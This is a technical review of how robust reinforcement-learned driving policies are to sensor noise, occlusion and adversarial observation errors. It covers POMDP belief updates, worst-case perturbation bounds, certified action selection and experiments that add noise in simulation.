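# Robustness of reinforcement-learned driving policies to sensor noise, occlusion and imperfect perception

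## How driving policies are trained and what a real car perceives

A driving policy is the function, usually a neural network, that turns what a car observes into steering and acceleration. Researchers often train such policies by deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Training mostly takes place in a simulator because failed trials on a public road could injure people. A simulator holds the exact position, size and speed of every road user and can easily pass all of it to the policy. A real car has to estimate these things from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances). These estimates contain errors and omit a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van. A policy is robust to the extent that it still drives well when it receives such estimates instead of the exact values.

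### Learning from reward and learning from examples

Reinforcement learning divides driving into short time steps. At each step, the policy receives an observation, such as the car's own speed, the lane ahead and the vehicles nearby, and picks an action, such as braking a little harder. The simulator then moves every vehicle forward by a fraction of a second and returns a reward, a number that researchers define to be, for example, positive for reaching a waypoint and negative for a collision. Training aims to maximize the discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward at the next, and γ a discount factor slightly below 1. With γ = 0.999 and steps of 0.3 seconds, a collision 30 seconds ahead keeps about 90% of its weight, so slowing down early for a distant danger can increase the return.

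The usual training algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving in the CARLA Simulator* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) describes as dominant. The current policy drives for a while and the computer records what happened. A separate network, the critic, estimates the return from each observation. If an action led to a higher return than estimated, its advantage A is positive and training makes that action more likely; if the return was lower, training makes it less likely. PPO keeps each change small by maximising the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A), where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. With ε = 0.2, making a good action more than 20% more likely in one round does not increase this average any further. The updated policy then drives again to collect fresh data.

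Large-scale driving research usually combines PPO with self-play, in which one policy controls every vehicle in the scene, each from its own observation. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that this saves computer time and memory because there is only one network to train. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), up to 64 vehicles per scenario share a policy, and at first they move randomly and crash often.

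Imitation learning works without a reward. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the network learns to predict what a recorded driver, usually a human, did in each situation. Its training data therefore contains few examples of situations that careful drivers avoid, which is a problem when the policy drifts into one. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on the consequences of its own mistakes, but this helps only with mistakes that occurred in training. A policy that has always received exact data has not been trained on inputs in which a car vanishes for half a second. Both kinds of policy can therefore fail under bad perception, but for different reasons, so a result for one is weak evidence about the other.

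Some recent work falls between reinforcement learning and imitation learning. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, add a little human driving data to self-play reinforcement learning. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), the traffic comes from self-play, but the policy learns by a variant of DAgger, a method in which the learner drives and a teacher supplies the correct action for the situations that result. Because that policy learns by imitation, its results belong with those for imitation-learned policies.

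### Simulators that supply objects and simulators that supply images

CARLA, an open-source simulator built on a game engine, renders streets as camera images and lidar points, and can add rain, darkness and low sun. Waymax, GPUDrive and PufferDrive skip the rendering and supply object-level input, which is a list of road users and lanes with their positions, sizes and speeds.

Developers skip image rendering because it is slow. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) report in *TerraZero* that image-rendering simulators run at tens of frames per second. On one server-grade graphics processor, they measured 745,000 agent-steps per second for PufferDrive, where one agent-step is one vehicle moved forward by one time step. They quote the Waymax developers' own figure of 319,000. GPUDrive reached 22,000 in their set-up, though its developers report roughly a million. Wu and colleagues work for Applied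 Intuition, whose own simulator is the fastest in the comparison, so the ranking deserves some caution, but simulators that skip rendering are far faster regardless of how they rank against each other. The largest self-play run described below used a trillion agent-steps. A single renderer producing 50 frames per second, one frame per step, would need more than 600 years to produce that many, and a thousand renderers in parallel would need over seven months.

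Faster rendering may narrow the gap. Gigapixel, the simulator behind *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, renders perspective views in large batches on the graphics processor, quickly enough for self-play. However, a result "in CARLA" does not necessarily involve perception, because CARLA can also provide exact bounding boxes and object labels.

### GIGAFLOW

GIGAFLOW is the best example of what object-level training can achieve and what it leaves out. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) simulated 38,400 worlds at once on eight graphics processors, with up to 150 agents in each. The policy drove 1.6 billion km in under ten days. The team estimated that computing cost less than $5 per million km, which puts the whole run under $8,000.

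The policy receives the car's own state (such as speed, steering angle and offset from the lane centre), points along the lanes and road edges, the state of nearby traffic lights, and the position, heading, velocity and size of the 20 nearest road users within 200 m. It does not receive images or other agents' destinations or driving styles. The simulator varies these destinations and styles at random, so some agents drive cautiously and a few run red lights.

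Without further training, this one policy beat specialised systems on three benchmarks, including CARLA, where it again had exact positions for all traffic. In a separate long-run test, it averaged over 3 million km between incidents, meaning a collision or a departure from the road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compared this with the human average in the United States of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. The comparison flatters the policy, mainly because the simulated cars did not have to detect anything. Every other driver was also a copy of the same policy, with its settings turned towards safety. The researchers had also removed the random disturbances to vehicle motion, raised the decision rate to 15 per second, and made each car's perceived size 10 cm larger on each side as a margin.

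GIGAFLOW's training only partly accounted for imperfect perception. The main text says that it models noise in the car's own state and partial observability of other agents and the map. According to the appendix, however, GIGAFLOW does not model occlusions explicitly and relies instead on the cap of 20 observed agents and the 200 m limit. It also drops 40% of road-edge points and 50% of lane points at random, partly to save memory and partly as a stand-in for sensor noise. The paper gives randomization ranges for vehicle size, vehicle dynamics and traffic-light timing, but none for errors in another car's measured position or speed.

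These substitutes differ from real perception faults. A cap on the number of agents removes the most distant ones, whereas a parked van hides the pedestrian right next to it. When map points are dropped at random, the neighbouring points still show the road's shape. Up to 5% of agents occasionally lose all information about other vehicles, to imitate inattentive drivers, but the training discards those agents' experience. The policy therefore practises avoiding such drivers without learning how to drive when it lacks that information itself. The network also has no memory, so it retains nothing about a cyclist who disappears behind a bus.

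There is some evidence on the other side. Two of the benchmarks, nuPlan and Waymax, replay recorded traffic that software has labelled from real sensor data, with occlusions, wrong or missing traffic-light states and obstacles that appear at the last moment. The policy collided in 15 of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios and 187 of 44,097 Waymax scenarios. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* attributes most of these collisions to flaws in the benchmarks, such as vehicles that appear inside the policy's own car. It also credits the random removal of traffic lights in training with a significant gain on nuPlan, where light states are often wrong. These results are encouraging but limited, because the scenarios last only 8 to 14 seconds and such labelling software normally runs after the drive on the complete recording, which makes its output cleaner than what a car can compute while driving. The paper's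 discussion makes no claim about physical cars, since all the work took place in simulation and largely abstracts perception away.

### How perception goes wrong

The faults of a real perception system fall into eight classes. The examples are illustrative.

| Fault | Example on the road | What reaches the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Random position and speed error | The car ahead is 20 m away, but successive estimates jump between 19 m and 21 m | A wrong value |
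| Missed object | The detector fails to pick out a cyclist in dark clothing who is in plain view | No entry |
| False object | Steam from a manhole registers as a vehicle | An entry for nothing |
| Swapped identity | Two pedestrians cross paths and the tracking software exchanges their histories | Plausible positions with the wrong past motion |
| Delay | Processing takes 0.2 s, during which an oncoming car closing at 100 km/h comes 5.6 m nearer | An outdated value |
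| Limited range | A fast motorcycle is still beyond sensor range when the car pulls out to overtake | No entry |
| Occlusion | A child stands behind a parked van | No entry |
| Degraded images | Rain, glare or blur hides the outline of a truck or the colour of a traffic light | More of all the faults above |

The important distinction is between a wrong measurement and a missing one. A wrong measurement still carries information, and if the errors in successive frames are independent, averaging four readings halves the typical error. Speed is harder to estimate than position. Two positions measured 0.1 s apart, each with a standard error of 0.2 m, give a speed with a standard error of 2.8 m/s, or about 10 km/h. Real errors also tend to persist from frame to frame, which makes averaging much less effective. For example, a detector that misjudges the length of a trailer will probably do so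 again a moment later.

A policy cannot average out a missing measurement. The object list for a street with a hidden child can be identical to the list for an empty street. This is an example of partial observability, where the current observation does not determine the state of the world. Memory helps if the child was visible a second earlier, but otherwise the policy has to act on what might be there. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 19 m to stop, not counting reaction time, so it cannot stop in time for a pedestrian who steps out 10 m ahead unless it had already slowed down. Missed and hidden objects are both absent from the list, but a detector may pick up a missed object in the next frame, while an occlusion lasts until the car or the road user moves.

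False objects create the opposite problem. A policy that brakes for every doubtful detection will brake for steam, which is dangerous when traffic is close behind. Training that only hides objects may push a policy towards caution without exposing it to the consequences of excessive caution.

### Measures of driving, and how a car that hardly moves can look safe

Researchers mostly report three measures. Collision rate is the share of test drives with at least one collision. Route completion is the percentage of the planned route the car covers. Distance per infraction is the total distance driven divided by the number of infractions, such as collisions, red lights run or departures from the road. CARLA's benchmark also has a driving score, which multiplies route completion by a penalty factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction.

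Collision rate alone favors policies that drive less. Suppose two policies are tested on 100 routes of 1 km each. One creeps along, covers 5% of each route before time runs out, and has one collision in total. The other completes every route and has five collisions. The first has the lower collision rate, 1% compared with 5%, but it drove only 5 km per collision, while the second drove 20 km. This matters for robustness research because a policy trained on noisy inputs can learn to drive less.

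*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) shows this effect in two self-play policies tested on a set of long CARLA routes. No single figure describes either policy fairly. A policy with a simple pooling network (Deep Sets) completed 36% of the average route, and a Transformer policy completed 67%. The Deep Sets policy hit other vehicles 0.38 times per kilometre, the unit in which CARLA counts infractions, and the Transformer 0.10 times, nearly a fourfold difference. Per route attempted, the difference shrinks to about twofold because the Deep Sets policy covered about half the distance. The Deep Sets policy even has the better penalty factor, 0.62 against 0.44, although much of that gap probably comes from the Transformer running red lights.

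### How common perfect inputs still are

Delavari and colleagues reviewed around 100 peer-reviewed papers on reinforcement learning in CARLA. They group the inputs by sensor type, not by whether a detector or the simulator produced them, so it is hard to tell from the review what percentage of policies get their inputs from each. Many policies use a front camera, and many others use a bird's-eye-view map, a grid seen from above whose cells carry labels such as drivable or occupied. In one study the map is a 64 × 64 image with the car in blue, the lanes in red and other vehicles in green. Roach, a widely copied expert policy trained with PPO, receives drivable areas, lane boundaries and pedestrians in separate layers. A simulator can draw such maps without error, but a real car has to build them from its sensors. Only some of the reviewed studies attempt anything similar, for example by constructing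 the map from lidar points.

Even the camera-based policies often have unrealistic inputs. Along with the image, several receive numbers such as the distance from the lane centre or the angle to the road, which CARLA can supply exactly. A policy may rely mainly on those numbers and make little use of the image, in which case robustness to a blurred image would prove little. Other studies use exact information only during training, for instance by giving it to the critic while the policy itself receives only the camera image and the car's speed. The policy can then move to a real car without losing any of its inputs.

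More recently, Sisask and colleagues trained a policy that they intend to put on a real vehicle in Tartu, Estonia. They trained it in PufferDrive on a detailed map of the city with 436 km of lanes. The policy receives the exact positions and speeds of the 63 nearest objects within 100 m. Their training did account for some real-world conditions. They withheld object classes, because their car's perception software does not distinguish pedestrians from vehicles. They also varied tyre friction and the response to steering and acceleration commands, and hid these values from the policy. The steering and acceleration response varied by only ±10%, but policies trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where the vehicle dynamics are more complex.

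They made no such provision for errors in what the policy observes. Even with perfect observation, the Transformer collided in 2.20% of Waymax scenarios, compared with 0.43% for GIGAFLOW. They consider it realistic to assume a perfect map for a single city, but not perfect detection, since walls hide some objects and detectors make mistakes. They conclude that training must include both occlusions and detection noise for their policies to work in practice.

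## What theory says about acting on wrong or missing observations

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the policy always receives the true state of the world. Its underlying model, the Markov decision process, allows for uncertainty about the outcome of an action but not about the current state. A simulator that supplies exact positions nearly meets this assumption, but a real car does not. Two extensions of the model allow for imperfect observations. In one, sensor errors and omissions occur with certain probabilities, and in the other, an imagined opponent chooses the most harmful errors.

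### Partial observability and belief

The probabilistic extension is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by six components, (S, A, T, R, Ω, O):

- S is the set of states. For a car, a state includes the position and speed of every road user, even those that no sensor can see.
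- A is the set of actions.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s.
- Ω is the set of possible observations.
- O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o once action a has led to state s′.

O describes all of a car's perception faults. If a detector misses cyclists in 20% of frames, O assigns probability 0.2 to an empty frame when a cyclist is in plain view. O can also describe faults that persist and observations that arrive late, but only if the state includes some of the recent past, such as whether the detector missed the same cyclist a moment ago.

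Since the policy cannot see the state, the most it can have is a belief b, which assigns a probability b(s) to every state. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum predicts how the state has changed since the last step. O then gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the denominator scales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

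For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a cyclist has stopped in the dark lane ahead. The detector misses a cyclist in 20% of frames and reports one who is not there in 1%. If it detects nothing in the next frame, the joint probability of that result is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 with a cyclist present and 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 without one. The belief in a cyclist therefore falls to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.891), or 2.2%. A second frame with no detection lowers it to 0.45% if the detector's misses are independent between frames.

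If a parked van blocks the view of that spot, an empty frame has a probability of 99% whether or not the cyclist is there, so the belief stays at 10% however many empty frames arrive. The policy should therefore drive differently than it would with a clear view, even though the object list is empty in both cases. It can only do so if its input also includes the blocked areas, which a plain object list leaves out.

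The best action depends on the whole belief, not just the most likely state. Suppose that braking carries a penalty of 1, a collision carries a penalty of 100, and braking always prevents the collision. Braking is worthwhile whenever the probability of a cyclist exceeds 1%, so the car should brake at 2.2% and drive on at 0.45%. The most likely state in both cases is an empty lane, so a policy that acted only on that state would not brake in either. Summarizing the belief as an average position with an error margin can also fail. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot that is almost certainly in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, which no single bell curve can represent.

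Kaelbling and colleagues also explain that a correctly computed belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that no further detail about past observations or actions would improve the estimate of the current state or increase the expected reward. The best policy therefore depends only on the belief. This result requires correct values for T and O, which are hard to get for a real detector. If rain raises the miss rate in the example to 60% and the calculation still uses 20%, the computed belief after two empty frames is 0.45%, while the true probability is 3.9%, so the car would drive on when it should brake.

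### Acting on a single frame

Many driving policies map the latest observation directly to an action, without keeping a belief about the hidden state. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, use a small example to show how much this can reduce the return. Two situations produce the same observation. In the first, action A gives a reward of R and leads to the second, where action B gives R and leads back. The wrong action gives a reward of −R and leaves the situation unchanged. With R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are as follows.

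| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Sees the true situation | 100 |
| Alternates between A and B, starting with the wrong one | 98 |
| Picks A or B at random in every frame | 0 |
| Always takes the same action, starting with the right one | −98 |

A policy that sees only the current frame and always reacts to it the same way chooses correctly once and is wrong at every later step. Choosing at random is much better because it is right half the time. The alternating policy does almost as well as one that sees the full state, but it has to remember its last action. The gaps between these policies grow in proportion to R, so Singh and colleagues conclude that confusing just two states can cause an arbitrarily large loss.

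Suppose a policy mistakes steam from a manhole for a stationary vehicle and stops behind it. If each frame still appears to show a stationary vehicle, a single-frame policy with a fixed reaction will wait for as long as the steam lasts. Kaelbling and colleagues note that fixed reactions to single observations tend to get trapped in loops. A policy that sometimes edges forward at random will eventually get away, but this is a poor remedy for a car because the policy will also sometimes edge towards a real vehicle. A policy with memory could take into account that it has waited for a minute while the "vehicle" kept changing shape.

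The example is an extreme case because its single frame contains no information. *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that policies without memory can do fairly well in many partially observable tasks, although finding the best such policy is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large problems. How much a car loses without memory depends on how often similar frames call for different actions. This is probably rare when the frame includes every vehicle's exact speed, which helps explain how GIGAFLOW's policy could drive so well without memory. It is more common when speed measurements are noisy and vehicles disappear behind one another.

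The exact belief-based methods that Kaelbling and colleagues describe are unworkable for driving because they have to list every state, and the positions of dozens of road users are continuous. Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, call methods that estimate the state from memory "notoriously expensive". In deep reinforcement learning, the standard practice under partial observability is instead to base the policy on the history of observations, according to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* by Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024). A recurrent network can do this by passing a set of numbers from each step to the next and learning what to store in them. Schott and colleagues cite evidence that such networks limit the effect of an error in a single frame. However, the stored numbers are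 not guaranteed to amount to a belief, and the network only learns to store what helped it during training.

### What one second of memory does for a speed estimate

Suppose a car's sensors measure the position of the vehicle ahead every 0.1 s, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 0.3 m. A speed calculated from two successive readings then has a standard error of √2 × 0.3/0.1 ≈ 4.2 m/s.

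If the speed is constant, remembering one second of readings and fitting a straight line to all 11 makes the estimate 15 times more accurate. The standard error of the line's slope is 0.3/√Σ(tᵢ − t̄)², where tᵢ are the times of the readings and t̄ is their average. The sum is 1.1 s², so the error is about 0.29 m/s, or 1 km/h.

If the vehicle ahead brakes, the line gives an outdated speed. Under steady braking, the line's slope equals the vehicle's speed in the middle of the window, half a second earlier. Half a second after the vehicle starts braking at 6 m/s², it has slowed by 3 m/s, but the fitted line shows a drop of only 0.6 m/s. After a full second, it has slowed by 6 m/s and the line shows a drop of 3 m/s. The table compares this with some alternatives.

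| Method | Random error | Overestimate of speed after 1 s of braking at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Last two readings | 4.2 m/s | 0.3 m/s |
| Line through 6 readings (0.5 s) | 0.7 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Line through 11 readings (1 s) | 0.3 m/s | 3.0 m/s |
| Parabola through 11 readings (1 s) | 1.1 m/s | 0 |

The parabola estimates the speed and the deceleration together. This removes the delay once the braking has lasted for the whole window, but it makes the random error almost four times as large as the line's. No method in the table has both the shortest delay and the smallest random error, and the right compromise depends on how often vehicles brake and how noisy the sensors are. A belief update would make this trade-off automatically because T contains the probability that the vehicle ahead starts braking. A recurrent network has to learn the trade-off from its training data. If the simulator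 supplied exact speeds throughout training, learning to average them brought no benefit.

The calculation also assumes independent errors. A constant error, such as a detector that always places the vehicle 0.3 m too far away, cancels out when the speed is calculated. An error that drifts by 0.3 m over the second adds 0.3 m/s to the speed estimate, and taking more readings within that second does not reduce this error.

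### Slowing down to see more

In a POMDP, an action can be worth taking solely for the information it provides. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. Opening the right door gives +10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and listening gives −1 but identifies the tiger's side correctly only 85% of the time. At first the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, so opening one is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45 on average. After one sound from the left, the tiger is on the left with a probability of 85%, and opening the right door is still worth −6.5 on average. Once the player has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other, the probability is 97% and opening the opposite door is worth about +6.7. The best long-run policy is to listen until that point. If listening is only 65% accurate, the player should listen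 until the difference is five, so less reliable observations require the player to listen for longer and remember more.

For a car, the equivalent of listening is to slow down, edge forward or move sideways in the lane to get a better view. Suppose a car is waiting at a junction where a parked lorry hides part of the main road. For illustration, say that pulling out safely has a reward of 10, a collision has a reward of −1,000, and there is a 5% chance that a vehicle is approaching behind the lorry. Pulling out blindly is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5 on average. Edging forward has a reward of −1 because of the delay, but it shows whether the road is clear. If the car then pulls out only when it is clear, this is worth 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5 on average. Edging forward is the best choice, even though it brings no reward by itself.

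Ordinary planning methods cannot account for this benefit. As Kaelbling and colleagues point out, plans for Markov decision processes assume that the state will be known with certainty when the plan is carried out. Suppose a planner accounts for its current uncertainty but assumes that it will know the state at the next step. At the junction, it calculates that waiting 0.1 s carries no penalty and will reveal whether the road is clear. Edging forward would reveal the same thing but carries a penalty of 1, so the planner waits. It repeats this calculation at every step, and the car never moves. The planner may still slow down near a parked van because a lower speed shortens the stopping distance, but it assigns no value to the better view.

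A policy trained on exact positions can behave more dangerously at the same junction. During training, its object list included every approaching vehicle, even those behind lorries, so an empty list always meant an empty road. Edging forward only delayed the car, so training would have discouraged it. With real sensors, the list is also empty when a lorry hides the only approaching vehicle, and the policy is likely to pull out. Adding memory after training would not help much, because the policy has never experienced situations where looking first was rewarded.

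### Observations altered by an opponent

POMDPs describe sensors that fail with known probabilities. These probabilities are often unknown, and average performance may hide a rare combination of errors that causes a crash. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, therefore study the worst case. Their state-adversarial Markov decision process adds to the ordinary model a set B(s) of false observations that an opponent may show the policy when the true state is s. The policy chooses its action from the false observation, but the true state and that action determine what happens next.

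If a vehicle is actually 20 m ahead, B(s) might contain all distances from 19 m to 21 m. A policy with memory could average out random noise of that size, but not the error from an opponent that shows 21 m in every frame where braking matters. Zhang and colleagues restrict the opponent to a fixed rule that depends only on the current true state.

Their results concern policies without memory. If the policy π is fixed, finding the worst opponent is an ordinary decision problem. The opponent's actions are the false observations it can show, and its reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed. The value Ṽ(s) of a state under the worst opponent satisfies

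Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)]

Here p(s′ | s, a), written T above, is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a. The policy chooses its action based on the false state ŝ, but the result depends on the true state s. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess for Ṽ leads to the correct value. The opponent can plan ahead, for example by settling for a small error now that puts the car where a later error causes a collision. Because the opponent's task is an ordinary decision problem, researchers can also train an opponent by reinforcement learning.

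Finding the best policy against such an opponent is harder, and there may be no policy that is best from every state. Zhang and colleagues prove the second point with an example that has three states and two actions, in which the opponent can show any state in place of any other. With a discount factor of 0.99, the policy that is best without an opponent earns 100 from every state, but an opponent who shows the wrong states reduces this to 0. A policy that picks either action with equal probability earns 50 from every state with or without the opponent, because its actions do not depend on the observed state. A policy that always takes the first action earns 100 from two of the states and 0 from the third.

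None of these policies is best from every state, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has a policy that is. To earn 100 from the two favourable states, a policy has to take the first action whatever the opponent shows, and it then earns 0 from the third state. The proof does not cover policies with memory. In this example, each action's outcome is deterministic, so a policy with memory that was given its starting state could track its position, ignore the false observations and earn the full 100.

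Zhang and colleagues also limit how much the opponent can cost a given policy. The limit depends on how much the policy's behaviour changes between a true observation and a false one. They measure this change by the total variation distance D, the largest difference between the probabilities that the policy gives to any group of actions in the two cases. D is 0 if the policy behaves identically and 1 if it never takes the same action. If D is the largest such distance over all states and all permitted false observations, then

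largest loss in value ≤ αD, with α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max|R|

This bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and α = 2 × (1 + 0.99/0.01²) = 19,802. If the opponent can change the policy's action probabilities by just 0.01, the bound allows a loss of 198, almost twice the largest possible return. To guarantee a loss of no more than 10, the change would have to stay below 0.0005. With γ = 0.999, which suits the long horizons of driving, a change of 0.01 gives a bound about 20 times the largest possible return. The bound is informative only for short horizons. With γ = 0.9, the same change gives a bound of 1.8, and the largest possible return is 10.

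Part of this looseness comes from the method of proof. If the policy has at least a 99% chance at every step of taking the same action as it would without the opponent, the chance that it never deviates in 100 steps is at least about 37%. Even if the first deviation cost all the reward from then on, the expected loss at γ = 0.99 would be at most about 50, not 198. The smaller figure is a meaningful guarantee, but it still allows the opponent to remove half of the return, so neither calculation could certify that a car is safe.

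The bound is more useful as a guide to training. It shows that a policy loses little if it reacts similarly to similar observations, and Zhang and colleagues derive a training penalty from this. The penalty has to be balanced against reward, because a policy that ignores its observations has a D of 0 and loses nothing to the opponent, but cannot drive. A good driving policy also has to change its behaviour sharply in response to some changes in observation. If B(s) includes the removal of a pedestrian from the object list, a sensible policy will brake when the pedestrian is listed and drive on when the pedestrian is missing. D is then close to 1, and at γ = 0.99 the bound is almost 200 times the largest possible return.

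### Certified bounds on actions

In *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) change how a trained network's actions are chosen, without retraining it. For each of a limited number of actions, the network estimates Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s. Normally, the policy takes the action with the highest value for the observed state. Everett and colleagues instead assume that the true state is within a known distance ε of the observed one, and take the action with the highest worst-case value over that range.

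Suppose that, at a pedestrian's observed position, driving straight on has a value of 0.9 and swerving has a value of 0.7. Across the pedestrian's possible positions, the value of driving straight on may fall to 0.2, while that of swerving falls only to 0.6. The ordinary rule selects driving straight on because it has the higher value at the observed position. The robust rule selects swerving because its worst-case value is higher.

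Calculating the exact minimum takes too long for real-time use, so Everett and colleagues compute a value that is guaranteed to lie at or below it. They start with the range of every input and work out the resulting range for each unit of the network, layer by layer. Each hidden unit outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. If the range is entirely positive or entirely negative, the unit is linear over that range and needs no approximation. If the range includes both signs, they enclose the unit's output between two parallel straight lines. For an input z between −1 and 3, the lines are 0.75z and 0.75z + 0.75. The network then has a linear lower bound, and a short formula gives that bound's minimum over all permitted inputs. Each input can have its own ε, so a pedestrian's position can be uncertain while the car's destination is exact.

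The method also bounds how much worse the chosen action can be than the best action for the unknown true state. The difference is at most the highest upper bound of any action minus the lower bound of the chosen one. If the highest upper bound in the example above is 0.95, swerving is at most 0.95 − 0.6 = 0.35 worse than the best action.

Everett and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that moves at 1 m/s and chooses among 11 headings to avoid one other agent. They disturbed only the other agent's measured position, either at random or in the direction most likely to mislead the network. Without the added check, collisions rose steeply as the disturbance grew. With the check, collisions fell as ε increased, and the average reward rose until ε reached about 0.1 m. Above about 0.2 m, the reward dropped markedly because the robot became too cautious. With ε at 2 m, the robot ran away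 from the other agent and never reached its goal, even in a scenario with no disturbance. A decision took 1.85 ms on average, compared with 0.30 ms for the unmodified network. That is fast enough for driving, but the network had only two layers of 64 units.

They also compared the method with the simpler remedy of treating the other agent as larger than it is, as GIGAFLOW's developers did by adding 10 cm to each side of a car. In the two cases examined, enlarging the agent to cover the whole range of uncertainty gave lower action values than the certified bounds, so it would make a robot more cautious than necessary.

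The guarantee assumes that the trained network's values are correct, and Everett and colleagues acknowledge that training does not achieve this exactly. If every value may be wrong by up to 0.1, the choice of action stays the same but the certificate widens by 0.2. The guarantee also requires a firm limit on measurement error, which bell-shaped noise does not have. Everett and colleagues suggest setting ε to two standard deviations, which covers about 95% of errors. At ten readings per second, the error in a single coordinate would then exceed the limit about once every two seconds. For the 0.3 m position error in the speed example, two standard deviations are 0.6 m, well above the level at which the simulated robot became too cautious. This comparison is only rough, because a road has more space than that simulation.

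The guarantee does not cover a pedestrian whom the detector missed or a van hides, because the method places a range around each number in the observation and that pedestrian has no numbers there. If the range were extended so that any empty slot in the object list could contain a pedestrian anywhere nearby, the car would hardly ever move, because the worst case would always include a person directly in front of it. Treating hidden pedestrians sensibly requires an estimate of how likely they are to be there, which a belief contains and a worst-case range does not. Everett and colleagues leave uncertainties of other shapes to future work.

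## Experiments that add artificial noise in a simulator

The simplest way to test how well a policy copes with imperfect perception is to add random errors to its inputs. Researchers train the policy in a simulator, freeze it, and run it through a set of test scenarios several times, making the errors larger each time. They then plot the collision rate or the return against the size of the errors.

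At each time step t, the simulator calculates the true observation oₜ and gives the policy oₜ + εₜ. The error εₜ usually comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The simulator still uses the true positions to move vehicles and count collisions.

These tests take little compute because they need neither a detector nor rendered images. However, the result depends heavily on which inputs receive noise, how often the error changes, whether the policy also trained with noise, and whether other software can override the policy. Having few test drives also leaves the collision rate uncertain. A policy that completes 100 drives without a collision may still have a true collision rate of up to 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

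### Early tests with noisy positions

Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, trained a policy for a three-lane freeway. Once per second, the policy chose to change lane, keep its speed, or accelerate or brake at 1 or 2 m/s². Its input was a grid of one-metre cells stretching from 60 m behind the car to 100 m ahead, and each occupied cell contained the speed of the vehicle there.

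They then added errors to the other vehicles' positions in proportion to distance, by up to 5% or 10%. With the 10% limit, a car 20 m ahead could appear up to 2 m too near or too far, and a car 100 m ahead up to 10 m. This pattern is reasonable for a single camera, which infers distance from the size of objects in the image and becomes less accurate further away. The policy had no collisions in 100 one-minute drives at either noise level, and none in another 200 drives where the surrounding drivers also made mistakes. Its average speed fell slightly, from 19.87 m/s with exact positions to 19.65 m/s with 10% errors.

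However, hand-written safety rules were active in all of these drives. Before each action, the software calculated a minimum time gap to the vehicle ahead, 2(v − v′)/d, where v is the car's speed, v′ is the speed of the vehicle ahead and d is the car's maximum deceleration. For example, if the car was 5 m/s faster than the vehicle ahead and its maximum deceleration was 5 m/s², the minimum gap was 2 s. Whenever the actual gap was shorter, the car braked fully until the speeds matched. Another rule blocked a lane change if the nearest vehicle behind in the new lane was faster than the car.

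Without these rules, the policy collided in 2% to 4% of drives even with exact positions. Makantasis and colleagues did not test the policy without the rules on noisy positions, so their result applies to the policy and rules together. The rules may be the main reason for it.

Duan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Self-Driving Decision-Making without Reliance on Labeled Driving Data*, added noise during training as well. On a simulated two-lane highway, one network chose between staying in lane and changing lane, and other networks controlled steering and acceleration. The inputs included the distance, speed and acceleration of the nearest vehicles ahead and behind in each lane. The noise was uniformly distributed, with limits of 1 m for distances to other vehicles, 1 km/h for their speeds, 0.3 m/s² for their accelerations and 5 cm for the car's own position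 in its lane.

After training ten policies, Duan and colleagues multiplied all the noise limits by the same factor and measured the policies' average reward. The reward changed little up to a factor of seven, which allows errors of up to 7 m in the distance to another vehicle and 35 cm in lane position. They conclude that current sensors can usually meet this requirement easily.

The test is easier than it appears from these numbers. The policy received a new random error 40 times per second, and its outputs were small changes to the steering angle and acceleration, so a single wrong reading hardly affected the car's path. At seven times the training noise, one distance reading has a standard error of about 4 m, but averaging 40 independent readings reduces this to 0.64 m. The networks had no memory for calculating such an average, but the gradual response of the steering and acceleration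 had a similar effect.

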